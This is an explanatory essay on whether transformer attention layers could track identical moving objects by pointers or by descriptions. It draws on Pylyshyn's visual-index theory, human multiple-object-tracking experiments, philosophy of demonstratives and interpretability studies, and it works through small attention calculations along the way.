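# Whether neural network attention tracks objects by pointers or by descriptions

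## Attention layers, identical objects and the tracking question

Tracking an object means keeping track of which thing it is while it moves among other things. Appearance is usually enough for this, since the objects in a scene differ in colour, size or shape, but it doesn't help when two objects look the same. Suppose two identical red discs, A on the left of a screen and B on the right, drift towards each other, meet, and drift apart. A photograph of the screen afterwards would look the same whether the discs passed each other, leaving A on the right, or bounced, leaving A on the left. To identify A, a system must therefore have kept some information from before the discs met.

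The two obvious candidates for what it brought along are a pointer and a description. A pointer is an internal state that stays with the disc without recording what the disc is like. A description is a stored set of properties, together with a search for whatever fits them. Since at least the 1980s, psychologists have debated which one human vision uses. The same question now arises for neural networks, especially transformers, the design behind current language models and many image and video models.

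Vision scientists use the term "correspondence problem" for the underlying difficulty of matching parts of the present input to parts of the earlier input. Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) report in their review, *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, that human vision often solves this problem by continuity in space and time. In the "tunnel effect", for example, an object slides behind a screen and something of a different colour, or even of a different kind, slides out at the other side, yet viewers may still see one object. They are more likely to do so if the two resemble each other, so appearance has some influence even when vision relies mainly on the object's path.

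Multiple object tracking experiments use identical items, so viewers can't tell the targets apart from the rest by appearance. The experimenter marks a few items as targets, often by making them flash. The marks then disappear and all the items move unpredictably for some seconds, after which the viewer reports which ones are the targets. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, ran an early version with ten white crosses, of which between one and five flashed for ten seconds. All ten then moved for 7 to 15 seconds, changing speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds, while the viewer stared at a square in the middle of the screen. Pylyshyn and Storm briefly turned one cross into a solid square, and the viewer had to press a key only if that cross was a target, rather than report all the targets at the end.

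Only the history of a given cross shows whether it is a target; the current display and a memory of an earlier display are not enough. Pylyshyn and Storm also kept the crosses at least 0.75 degrees of visual angle apart so that it was never ambiguous which was which, unlike in the display of two discs whose paths cross. People can do the task with as many as five targets, though they make more mistakes as the number of targets increases.

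### What an attention layer computes

A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). In a model that takes images, a token usually represents a small square patch of the picture. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and the network's layers revise that vector one after another.

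The running vector at each token is called its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added since. Layers read from the stream and write back into it, but no computation happens in the stream itself. What one layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them deletes it.

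A transformer alternates between attention layers, in which each token gathers information from other tokens, and small feed-forward networks, which process each token separately. Information passes between tokens only in the attention layers, so if the state at one token depends on an object elsewhere in the input, that information came through an attention layer.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who introduced the transformer, gave each layer eight heads. Each head multiplies every token's residual stream by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a folder, and the value like the contents of the folder. With the queries of all tokens stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and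 the keys and values stacked likewise in K and V, the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The dot product is large when the two vectors have large entries of the same sign in the same places. Dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, so dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, keeps the scores in a range where the network can still learn. Softmax then turns the scores for each query into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The head's output for a token is the weighted average of all the values. Another learned matrix converts this average to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result there. In most language models, a mask also sets the weight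 of every later token to zero, so a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens.

Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it reads. Queries and keys determine where it reads, and values determine what it reads. This matters for tracking because it lets a head find an item by its colour and return its position, or the reverse.

Attention layers differ from visual attention, which psychologists define as the limited human capacity to select some of what is in view for further processing. *Attending to Moving Objects* (Holcombe, 2023) reports that people can track only a limited number of moving objects, and that the number varies with the display. An attention layer has no comparable limit built into it. Every token has its own query, and the layer compares all the queries with all the keys they may read from in one step. The weights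 for a single query do compete, since they must add up to one, but this is because the layer computes a weighted average, not because its capacity is scarce. The two kinds of attention may have something in common, but their shared name is not evidence that they do.

### Two identical keys

A small example shows what an attention layer does with duplicates. Suppose a head's queries and keys have four entries, which represent how red, how blue, how disc-shaped and how far left an item is. The last entry is zero for now. (The entries of real keys are rarely so easy to interpret.) The screen shows the target, red disc A, along with an identical red disc B and a blue disc. The values carry each item's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 100. The query for a red disc is (2, 0, 2, 0).

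| Item | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value (position) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red disc A (target) | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.468 | 10 |
| Red disc B | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.468 | 90 |
| Blue disc | (0, 2, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.063 | 30 |

The output is 0.468 × 10 + 0.468 × 90 + 0.063 × 30, or about 48.7, where there is no disc. The head has averaged the positions of the two red discs, with a small contribution from the blue one because it is also a disc. If B had been the target, the keys, values and query would have been the same, so the output would have been too. We therefore can't tell from the output which red disc is the target.

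A sharper query can't separate the two red discs. Multiplying every entry of the query by ten makes the scores 40, 40 and 20, which reduces the blue disc's weight to about a billionth but still gives each red disc one half. Equal keys have equal dot products with any query, and softmax gives equal weights to equal scores, so none of n identical keys can have more than 1/n of the weight. Even a bigger network has to make the keys differ to give one red disc more weight than the other.

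The usual way to make identical tokens differ is to encode their positions. Matching queries against keys takes no account of order, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's starting vector a pattern of sines and cosines that depends on the token's place in the sequence. Without either such an addition or a mask that lets different tokens read from different places, two tokens that start out the same have the same queries, receive the same mixtures and remain the same through every layer.

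Suppose the fourth entry of each key in the example now encodes position, with 1 for disc A at the left, −1 for disc B at the right, and 0.5 for the blue disc. Let the query be (2, 0, 2, 2), which describes a red disc on the left. The scores for A, B and the blue disc become 5, 3 and 2.5, which breaks the tie between A and B and gives the three discs 82, 11 and 7 per cent of the weight.

After the discs cross, A is at the right and B at the left, so the same query gives 82 per cent of the weight to B. The query still picks out a red disc on the left, but that disc is no longer A. To stay with A, the network has to revise the query as A moves. At the crossing itself the two positions coincide, so the network can't use position to decide how to revise it. It might be able to use direction of motion, if an earlier layer has computed it. Pylyshyn and Storm considered a similar method for human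 viewers, in which visual attention visits the targets in turn to update a table of their locations. The arithmetic is the same whether a system that works this way is following A or repeatedly looking up a description that happens to fit A.

### Binding, and how it differs from tracking

Identical discs are a hard case for a network even if it gets every property of every object right. Objects that differ raise another difficulty, the binding problem, which is how to represent which properties belong to the same object. Suppose one picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle. A system that registers only which properties are present produces the same list of red, blue, square and circle for both pictures. If asked whether each picture contains a blue circle, it can't answer correctly both times.

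One remedy is to have a separate unit for every combination. Peters and Kriegeskorte point out that the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need twenty units if each property has its own, but a hundred if each pair does. With ten textures as well, the triples need a thousand. Such a system could also represent only combinations it had learned, whereas people can easily picture a triangular book with a hole through it. Another remedy is to process the objects one at a time, so that properties active at the same time belong to the same object. Many psychologists think that human vision does this when there is time.

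Vision-language models, which take both images and text, have trouble with binding. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. They first showed it single coloured shapes and measured how similar its internal states were for each pair of shapes. If the model builds its states from reusable parts, its state for a red square should be somewhat similar to its state for a red circle. If it has a separate code for each combination, the state for a red square should be no closer to that for a red circle than to any other. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and at 0.63 with the second. The team then asked the model to search for a target, such as a green T, among distractors, some of which shared the target's colour or shape. The weight in the attention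 layers went mainly to the distractors that shared a property with the target. Similarly, the blue disc in the worked example gets 6 per cent of the weight merely for being a disc.

But a network can solve binding without solving tracking. The two discs are both red, so a network could bind colour to shape perfectly and still face the tie between them. To track a disc, it must link the disc it sees now to the same disc earlier. Tracking can also succeed when binding is poor, at least in people. *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* reports experiments in which observers could pick out the targets but were poor at recalling which target was which.

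Haputhanthri and colleagues attribute the binding errors to the misplaced weight, but the measurement alone shows only where the weight went. To find out what an internal state causes, researchers change it and watch the output. The standard method is activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts for a language model. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one state with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that state carries some of the difference between the two prompts.

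The same could be done with the discs, using two videos that differ only in which disc has the mark at the start. An experimenter would copy a state from the middle of one run into the other and see whether the network now names the other disc. If it does, the state carries information about which disc is the target, but not necessarily as a pointer. The state might hold a place on the screen, or a place and a direction, and the patched network would give the same answer. Researchers already use the word "pointer" for cases where this is open. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), for example, describes heads in vision-language models that use a "pointer" in their queries to look back at the part of an image where the answer is. Such a query could be doing no more than the fourth entry did in the example. The tracking question is whether a network that follows one object among identical ones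 carries forward a state that stays with that individual, or a description, place included, that it has to match afresh each time.

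## What separates a pointer from a description

A description picks out an object by its properties, so "red disc" refers to whatever is currently red and a disc. If the screen shows one red disc, the description refers to that disc. If there are none it refers to nothing, and if there are two it doesn't refer to either in particular. Only the stored properties and the current scene matter, so two scenes that look the same give the same result, however they came about.

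A pointer picks out an object by its history. Some event, such as a flash, connects an internal state to one object, and the state keeps referring to that object however its appearance changes. A system can use the state to read the object's current properties. Two scenes that look the same may give different results, because the result depends on which object flashed and where it has gone since.

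Philosophers of language draw a similar line between definite descriptions, such as "the largest house in town", and demonstratives, such as "that house". Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, point out that the largest house in town may be one house today and another next year. "That house", said while pointing, stays with the house the speaker pointed at, which is why Saul Kripke counted such expressions as "rigid designators". Philosophers disagree about how demonstratives do this. On the account that goes back to Frege, a demonstrative has a sense that describes its object, so it is a hidden description. On David Kaplan's account, it has no sense and contributes only the object. Raftopoulos and Müller take a middle position, which is the closest of the three to a pointer in vision. They hold that a demonstrative presents its object in a particular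 way, but through a causal chain that starts with seeing the object, not through a description.

This kind of reference is called "deictic", from the Greek for pointing. People can also point with their eyes. When they copy a pattern of coloured blocks, they tend to look back at it for each new piece of information instead of memorising it, and where they look determines which block the next step is about.

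### Does some reference have to come before description?

Pylyshyn (2001), in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, argued that human vision can't work by description alone. It also needs pointers, which he called visual indexes or FINSTs (for "fingers of instantiation"), and he estimated that people have four or five of them. His argument has three main premises:

1. A description can't pick out one of two duplicates.
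2. Viewers build up their representation of a scene gradually, while its objects move and change, so they need a way to add each new fact to the record of the right object.
3. To judge that a description fits a thing, a viewer must already have picked out that thing.

If all three are true, some reference has to come before any description. Pylyshyn called such reference "preconceptual", meaning that it doesn't require the viewer to classify the object.

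The obvious objection to the premise about duplicates is that a detailed enough description always fits only one object. Two discs can't be in the same place at the same time, so "the red disc at the left edge now" fits only one of them, and "the disc that flashed ten seconds ago" does too. Pylyshyn himself concedes that a unique description would be enough in principle.

A unique description isn't enough to track one of several identical discs once they move. A description by place is easy to check against the screen, but it becomes false as soon as the disc moves. A description by history stays true, but nothing on the screen now shows which disc flashed, so only a viewer who has already followed the disc can apply it. The premise should therefore be that unique descriptions of duplicates exist, but when the duplicates move, no fixed description can both remain true of the target and be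 checkable from the current display.

An older worry about rich descriptions, raised by P. F. Strawson, is that some other part of the universe might contain an exact copy of the scene, including the flash. Bayne (2005) explains in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound* that Strawson's remedy was to link the description to something the speaker can identify demonstratively, as in "the left edge of this screen". This gives Pylyshyn only limited support, because one demonstrative for the whole screen is enough to fix every place on it, whereas he needs one for each object. A network doesn't need even that one, since its coordinates are always those of the image it receives.

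To support the premise about updating, Pylyshyn used a line drawing of a cube. Suppose a viewer has registered that the drawing has twelve lines and now notices that one is longer than the rest. The viewer needs to add this fact to the record of that line. Lines in a geometry textbook have labels, but objects in the world don't. A viewer who had only descriptions would have to notice that the long line also has some property P, search memory for the record of a line with P, and add the new fact there. This fails if the line has since lost P, if its record never mentioned P, or if several records mention P. A viewer with a pointer to the line could add the fact to its record without this search.

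One objection is that objects rarely change in every respect at once. A red disc that turns blue is still a disc in the same place, and one that moves a little is still red. If a viewer updates the descriptions often enough, the closest match will nearly always be the right object. Pylyshyn replies that even when a scene changes gradually or not at all, the viewer must still link each new observation to an old record. That is true, but finding the closest match is a way of linking them. He and Storm had evidence that viewers don't do this by checking the targets one at a time, but he allows in a footnote that the visual system might encode the places of all the targets in parallel. So this premise shows that vision must link new observations to old records, but not that it does so without using properties.

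The premise about prior reference is the most philosophical of the three. Pylyshyn argues that a viewer with only descriptions would have no independent way to select the thing a description is supposed to fit. The same problem arises with relations, because a viewer must pick out three particular dots before seeing that they lie on a straight line. It also arises with reaching, because a person can reach only for a particular thing, not for something red in general.

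An attention layer seems to be a counterexample to Pylyshyn's claim that reference must come before description, since nothing picks out disc A before the matching begins. A defender of Pylyshyn could answer that the layer compares the query with tokens, which are already separate items before the comparison. But in an image model the tokens are patches, and a disc may cover several patches or share one with a neighbouring disc. For a transformer, then, the argument shows that reference to parts of the input comes before description, but leaves open whether reference to objects does.

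One objection to this conclusion is that an index attaches to a disc because the disc has certain properties, such as having just appeared, so properties pick out the disc even here. Pylyshyn answers that depending on a property is different from encoding it. A magnet sticks to a steel door because the door is steel, but the magnet contains no record of that fact. His rough test for the difference is whether the connection could be false of its object, as a description can be. A purely causal connection can break, but it can't be false.

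### Four criteria and three test cases

Applied to the inside of a network, the definitions come down to four criteria for calling a state a pointer to an object:

- It is independent of content: the state would be the same if the object had looked different.
- It persists when the object's properties change.
- It separates duplicates, so that pointers to two identical objects differ.
- Following it, which programmers call dereferencing, returns the properties the object has now, not a copy stored earlier.

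Pylyshyn (1998) already says most of this in *The Role of Visual Indexes in Spatial Vision and Imagery*, where he compares a visual index to the index of a book in a library or of a data structure in a computer. He adds that a viewer can reach an indexed object without searching for it. That condition is not among the four because an attention layer always has to search the keys, so it could not meet the condition.

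A pointer must meet all four criteria. A note that reads "target 1" is independent of content and persists through any change, but nobody can use it to find the target.

Suppose disc A and its duplicate B are both red, and A then turns blue. The description "red disc" now fits only B, while a pointer stays with A and gives its colour as blue. A description of A's location would also stay with A, so a network that keeps track of A may be using a description that leaves out colour rather than a pointer.

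Next, A and B swap places, moving slowly along curved paths that never meet. The description "red disc on the left" again switches to B, while a pointer follows A to the right. The test is fair only if the movement is visible. If the discs swapped between two frames, the input would be the same as if they had stayed still, and no system could detect the swap.

Finally, suppose A slides behind a screen, an experimenter secretly replaces it, and the replacement comes out the other side. Strictly speaking, a pointer to A should now lead to wherever A is, or return nothing, but real mechanisms are less strict. Pylyshyn reports experiments with Brian Scholl in which viewers kept tracking items that disappeared gradually along an edge and came back the same way, but did much worse when the items vanished suddenly or shrank to a point. A mechanism of this kind would accept a replacement that came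 out at the right time and place. Pylyshyn would not have to call that a mistake, because he defines a visual object as whatever early vision follows as one thing. But then an index stays with its object by definition, so it seems better to say that a pointer can end up on the wrong individual.

If the replacement looks just like A, a description and a pointer both lead to it, so the case doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms. A blue replacement is more useful if B is still in view elsewhere, because the description "red disc" then leads to B, while a pointer that relies on continuous motion leads to the blue disc. The table gives the results of all three cases and includes two kinds of location code, one fixed and one updated as A moves.

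| Event | Pointer to A | "Red disc" | Fixed location | Updated location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A turns blue without moving | A | B | A | A |
| A and B visibly swap places | A | A and B tie | B | A |
| A goes behind a screen and a blue disc comes out | The blue disc, by a slip | B | The place A left | The blue disc, if updating continues behind the screen |

The updated location gives the same results as the pointer in every row.

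### Is a location code a pointer?

A stored location is arguably a description, because location is a property like any other and a stored location refers to whatever happens to be there. Pylyshyn treated tracking by stored locations as tracking by description because, he wrote, location was the only descriptor unique to each item at any instant in the tracking experiments. He also suggested that vision may detect an object first and determine its location, like its colour, only afterwards.

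Some evidence suggests the reverse. In a 1985 experiment that Pylyshyn discusses, Mary Jo Nissen gave people a colour as a cue and asked for the location and shape of the item with that colour. The probability of getting both right equalled the probability of getting the location from the colour multiplied by the probability of getting the shape from the location. One would expect this if people used the colour to find the location and then the location to find the shape. But Pylyshyn points out that Nissen's items stood still, so people might equally have used the colour to find the object and then the object to find its shape.

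In favour of calling it a pointer, a pointer in software simply is a location, namely an address in the computer's memory. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, carry this over to transformers. The counterpart of a memory address, they suggest, is a positional code that refers to a particular token. If tᵢ is the vector at one token and pⱼ is the code for position j, the first token can refer to the token at j by holding

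tᵢ + A pⱼ

where the matrix A keeps the reference distinct from the rest of the token's information. On this view a location code is the standard example of a pointer.

Each view is right about some cases, depending on whether the thing being referred to can move. The seventeenth token of a text remains the seventeenth for as long as the model is processing the text. Each layer may revise the residual stream at position 17, and anything that reads from that position gets the latest version. Position 17 also differs from position 40 even if both hold the word "disc". So a fixed address meets all four criteria as a pointer to a token. In a video, patch 17 is a fixed part of the picture, and discs pass through it. The code for patch 17 is a pointer to the patch, but it refers to disc A only by the description "whatever is in patch 17".

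It is less clear whether a location is a pointer or a description when something updates it. In software, for example, some programs move data in memory to close gaps, and rewrite every pointer to that data when they do. Programmers treat the new address as the same reference because they can rely on the rewriting. A visual system has no such guarantee and has to work out where the disc went.

The system might update A's stored location by matching, which means looking near the old location for a red disc and storing the new coordinates. Each new location then comes from applying a description, so the system loses A whenever the description fails to single it out, for instance if A turns blue just as B passes close by. Pylyshyn prefers a mechanism he took from Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman, in which the most active spot on a map of the visual field wins a competition and receives a signal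 that reads the properties there. The winning spot also raises the activity of its neighbours, so when the disc moves a little, the winning spot moves with it. Pylyshyn stresses that this process encodes no property of the disc, not even its location.

It is hard to accept that this mechanism doesn't encode location, because anyone who recorded the activity on the map could read off where the disc is. Raising the activity of neighbouring spots also favours whatever is closest to the last location, so the closest-match rule is built into the wiring. Pylyshyn would reply that the cognitive system doesn't use an encoding of location here, and that this is what matters. His distinction may be usable for people, if early vision really is separate from thought. But in a trained network, all the rules are in the weights, and nobody has marked out which parts are wiring and which are cognition.

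We can still ask which properties a network relies on to update its location code. If the updating depends only on continuous motion, the code will stay with A through any change of colour or shape, and will fail mainly when another disc comes too close. The code and the process that updates it then work together as a pointer, even though the code contains only a location at any instant. If the updating also depends on colour, the network is repeatedly applying a description. A single snapshot of the network can't distinguish the two cases, because the stored coordinates may be identical.

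A pointer need not depend on place. Pylyshyn mentions experiments in which observers tracked objects that shared one location and changed their features instead of moving. Tracking still required some kind of continuity, though not continuity of place.

### Pointers and object files

Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system opens an object file, a temporary record of one object's properties, when the object appears and adds to it while following the object. On Pylyshyn's account, the file contains the description and the index ties the file to its object. Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that an index might be an object file in its first phase, before it contains any features.

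Raftopoulos and Müller hold that the object file itself picks out the object. At first the file contains only information about where the object is and has been, and colour and shape are added later. If they are right, the pointer is just the file's first entry, and the dispute about location codes applies to that entry too. *Visual Reference and Iconic Content* (2022) frames the disagreement more generally, as whether visual reference works through states that represent something or is simply built into the architecture of vision. It defends the former view and treats object files as icons that stand for objects.

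Whichever account is right, pointers and descriptions are worth distinguishing when studying a network because they go wrong in different ways. Suppose A is red, then turns blue, and nothing updates its file. A system that consults the file will report that A is red, while one that follows a pointer to A will report that it is blue. The answer "red" doesn't rule out a pointer, since the system may have a good pointer and an old file. If A has stayed red, the same answer doesn't show that the system has a pointer, because the file alone would be enough to produce it.

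A person can also have two files for one object. Raftopoulos and Müller use an example from Brian Loar, in which Smith and Jones see the same man on the train every morning. One evening they see him interviewed on television without recognising him. Smith says "he is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. Jones has one file for the man on the train and another for the man on television. Both files are connected to the right man, but neither includes the information that the two are the same person. A pointer can therefore track one object over time without showing whether another pointer refers to the same object.

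### Writing a key as content plus index

An attention layer could treat duplicates differently if each key had two parts, a vector c that encodes what the item is like and a vector b that serves as its index:

k = c + b, and therefore q·k = q·c + q·b

The term q·c measures how well the item fits a description, and q·b measures whether it is the item the query is pointing to. For two duplicates the content terms are equal and cancel, so the ratio of their weights depends only on the index:

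weight of A / weight of B = exp(q·(b_A − b_B)/√d)

If b_A and b_B are the same, the ratio is one, which is the tie between the two red discs in the earlier example.

Adding a five-entry index to each key's existing four entries breaks the tie. The keys now have nine entries, so the head divides the scores by √9, or 3. Red disc A has the index (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), red disc B has (0, 2, 0, 0, 0), and the blue disc has (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). The content part of the query is still (2, 0, 2, 0), for a red disc, and its index part is (6, 0, 0, 0, 0), which matches only A. Before the division, A scores 8 + 12 = 20, B scores 8, and the blue disc scores 4. The table gives the weights for queries with either part alone or both, before and after A turns blue.

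| Parts of the query | Colour of A | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of the blue disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | Red | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.116 |
| Content and index | Red | 0.977 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Index only | Red | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Content only | Blue | 0.173 | 0.655 | 0.173 |
| Content and index | Blue | 0.919 | 0.064 | 0.017 |
| Index only | Blue | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

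When A changes colour, a query with only content switches to B, a query with only the index is unaffected, and a query with both stays with A but gives it slightly less weight than before. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025), which splits keys into content and position in much the same way, shows that this happens because softmax turns a sum of scores into a product of factors. The index makes A's weight about 55 times B's, and the change of colour multiplies that ratio by about a quarter, which leaves A with 14 times the weight of B. With a weaker index, the change of colour could have given B more weight than A.

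Any vector can be written as the sum of two others in infinitely many ways, so the split into c and b is informative about a network only if c and b can vary separately. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, trained a single attention head on a task where they knew the parts in advance. Each item had two hidden codes and a label. The head received a cue with the same two codes as one of the items and had to return that item's label. To isolate one code, they compared keys that matched the query on that code with keys that didn't, while keeping the other code fixed. When they swapped both codes between two keys, all the attention weight moved from one item to the other, whereas swapping random parts of the same size moved much less.

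The separation worked only when the head had enough dimensions for both codes. With fewer, the codes shared dimensions and interfered with each other. Lee and colleagues also warn that their method finds the features the experimenter chose to look for, which may not be the units the network uses.

In larger models, researchers can sometimes measure content and position separately because the architecture keeps them partly apart. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines an attention head that helps a model match brackets. The model encodes position by rotating 64 of the 256 entries in the head's queries and keys, leaving the other 192 unchanged. The head gave its largest weight to the matching opening bracket in 17.6 per cent of cases, compared with 15.3 per cent using only the unrotated entries and 0.04 per cent using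 only the rotated ones. Replacing the bracket's key with that of a different type of bracket at the same position cut the average weight on that position by about two thirds. So this head relies largely on content, although the unrotated entries could also include an index that the network learned for itself.

Each of the four criteria puts a condition on the split. Independence of content requires that b not vary with c, so b could be arbitrary. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme in which two tokens belong together if they carry nearly the same identifier, and they note that the identifiers might be effectively random. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (2026) estimates such a vector in a language model by averaging queries and keys over a hundred prompts with randomly chosen words, so that differences in content cancel out.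 It then shifts the resulting direction to test whether the head reads from somewhere else.

"Whatever carries ticket 1" is itself a description in form, as is anything else a query can look for. Whether the ticket works as a pointer depends on how the item got it. If the network gave A the ticket because A was red, the ticket is only shorthand for a description, but if A got it by flashing and has kept it since, it works as a pointer.

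Attention can separate duplicates only if b_A and b_B differ in a direction that the query is sensitive to, and by enough to outweigh any difference in content. This is the easiest condition to meet, and a fixed position code meets it.

Whether the index returns an object's current properties depends more on the values than on b. *Attention as Binding* (2025) compares keys to roles and values to their fillers, and a role can stay the same while its filler changes. To return the new filler, the network has to recompute the value when the object changes, but in most language models the mask prevents this for earlier tokens. If a text says that the disc is red and later that someone painted it blue, the states at the first mention of the disc contain nothing about the paint. An index that leads back to those states returns the old colour, however well it distinguishes the disc from its duplicates.

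Persistence is the hardest condition. In the example, suppose the two red discs swap places, so that A is now at 90 and B at 10. If b has stayed with A, a query with only the index part gives an output of about 87, close to A's new position. If b was a code for the left side of the screen, it now belongs to B's key, and the output is about 12. To get the first result in a video, the network has to put A's index on a different token in each frame, because the patch that contains A keeps changing. In a related point about the idea that viewers "tag" the objects they follow, Pylyshyn argued that a tag on an internal representation doesn't help them get back to the object in the world. A network can write an index on the token that contains A in one frame, but the next frame's tokens arrive without it. To write it there, the network first has to identify which new token contains A, which is the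 correspondence problem again.

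## What human tracking experiments show about pointers

People solve the correspondence problem for several identical objects at once, though not perfectly. In the experiment with ten white crosses, viewers noticed 97.9 per cent of the flashes on a target when they followed one target, and 85.6 per cent when they followed five. On 4.9 per cent of trials they pressed the key for a cross that wasn't a target. Pylyshyn and Storm stopped any trial in which a viewer's eyes strayed more than two degrees from the central square, so the viewers weren't looking from one target to the next.

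The viewers could still have been shifting attention from one target to the next, since people can do that without moving their eyes. A viewer who tracked this way would need only a table of places, with no pointers.

### The case against a single moving spotlight

Pylyshyn and Storm worked out how such a viewer would have to proceed. At the start, the viewer attends to each flashing target in turn and stores its coordinates. Once the items move, the viewer attends to the first stored place, takes the nearest item to be the target, replaces the old coordinates with that item's, and moves on to the next stored place. The method fails when another item is nearer to the stored place than the target is. From then on, the viewer follows the wrong item without knowing it.

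A second experiment made such mistakes likely. Four targets and four nontargets moved at about 7.6 degrees a second on average and changed speed and direction every 100 to 150 milliseconds. Each target always had another item within 1.5 degrees. The shortest route through all four targets averaged 34 degrees. By a middle estimate, visual attention takes about 20 milliseconds to move one degree, so one round would take 680 milliseconds, in which a target travels about 5 degrees. By the fastest estimate, 4 milliseconds per degree, a round would take 136 milliseconds and a target would travel about one degree, which can still leave a neighbour closer than the target to the stored place.

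The objects moved for up to four seconds. Then a flash appeared on a target, a nontarget or somewhere else, and the viewer pressed one of three keys to say which. Pylyshyn and Storm applied the scanning method to the same animations the viewers saw. The table compares the scores for flashes on a target.

| Strategy | Correct |
|---|---|
| Scanning at 4 ms per degree, using stored places | under 8% |
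| Scanning at 4 ms per degree, using predicted places | under 20% |
| Scanning at 20 ms per degree, using predicted places, with lucky recoveries | 39.8% |
| Instant jumps, with 100 ms spent on each target | 30.6% |
| Following three targets and guessing about the fourth | 78.6% |
| Human viewers | 87.1% |

The two lowest predictions assume that a viewer who loses a target never gets it back. The 39.8 per cent figure comes from a simulation in which scanning could land on a lost target again by chance. Using a target's motion to predict its position helped little because the items changed direction so often.

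Guessing doesn't close the gap either. If scanning succeeds with probability p and the viewer guesses among the three keys whenever it fails, the score is p + (1 − p)/3, which raises 39.8 per cent to about 60 per cent. Even this is an overestimate, because a viewer who has drifted onto the wrong item usually can't tell that they should guess.

The experiment therefore rules out a single spotlight that visits the targets in turn at the speeds then reported, but it doesn't show that people use pointers. Viewers made more errors and responded more slowly as the number of targets grew, possibly because they follow all the targets in parallel and divide a limited resource among them. Pylyshyn and Storm left the choice open but preferred a different explanation, in which indexes follow the targets without effort and the viewer checks the indexed items one by one after a flash.

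The results are also consistent with viewers storing the targets' locations and updating them in parallel, which Pylyshyn later allowed as a possibility. Stored locations that are updated this way are hard to tell from pointers.

### Which targets, but not which is which

If a viewer follows four targets with four pointers, the pointers should preserve which target is which. Suppose an experimenter labels the targets 1 to 4 before they move. The viewer only has to remember which pointer goes with which label, and these pairings stay the same however the targets move. So a viewer who can still pick out target 3 at the end should also be able to say that it is number 3.

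Pylyshyn's observers in *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* often couldn't say which target was which, whether he had identified the targets by numbers or by their starting places. Ayare and Srivastava, in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* (2024), give some of his figures for four targets among eight items. After ten seconds, observers still had 70 per cent of the targets but gave the right label for only 30 per cent. Labelling the targets they still had at random would have got 17.5 per cent right. The observers knew something about which target was which, but much less than they should have known if they were using pointers.

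Pylyshyn's explanation was that observers confuse targets that pass close to each other. If the pointers to two targets swap, the observer still tracks both targets but mislabels them, whereas if a pointer slips to a nontarget, the observer loses the target too. Pylyshyn found that observers confused two targets with each other more often than they confused a target with a nontarget. Closeness alone doesn't explain this difference, because a pointer should slip just as easily to a nearby nontarget that looks identical. He suggested that observers suppress the nontargets, which would make a pointer less likely to slip to them.

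Ayare and Srivastava measured how the gap between tracking and labelling depends on the number of targets. Thirteen people followed between one and eight targets among fourteen small circles for five seconds, then picked out the targets and numbered them. With two targets, the Bayes factor for a gap was 0.61, so the data were slightly more likely if there was no gap. The factor was 17.7 with three targets, 173 with four, and in the hundreds of thousands with eight.

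The circles could cross in this experiment, so pointers that slip could still explain the result. Ayare and Srivastava therefore ran another with twelve people and kept all the items at least four degrees apart. Each person first found the highest speed at which they could follow two, three or four targets without error. They then followed labelled targets at that speed, with only one nontarget present. The circles moved on curved paths that kept changing their order on the screen. Even after the few trials with tracking errors were excluded, people mislabelled an average of 5.8 per cent of targets when there were two, 15.4 per cent when there were three and 20 per cent when there were four. The evidence for genuine errors was strong with three or four targets but inconclusive with two.

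Ayare and Srivastava used only motion sequences on which their own account of labelling predicted mistakes, with no comparison sequences in which the circles moved as fast but stayed in order. Their results show that people mislabel targets that never come close to each other, but not that the changes of order caused the errors.

### A model that tracks without indexes

To show that people could do all this without an index for each target, Ayare and Srivastava built a computer model with two maps of the screen. One map records where there are items and updates itself automatically. The other records which places the viewer is attending to. At the start, the marks on the attended map are at the places of the targets, and as the items move, the model repeats four steps:

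1. It chooses one marked place to update. It can make only about 30 updates a second for all the marks together.
2. If there is still an item at that place, the mark stays where it is.
3. If the item has gone, the model searches outwards from the place and moves the mark to the nearest item.
4. If there is no item within a set distance, the model deletes the mark.

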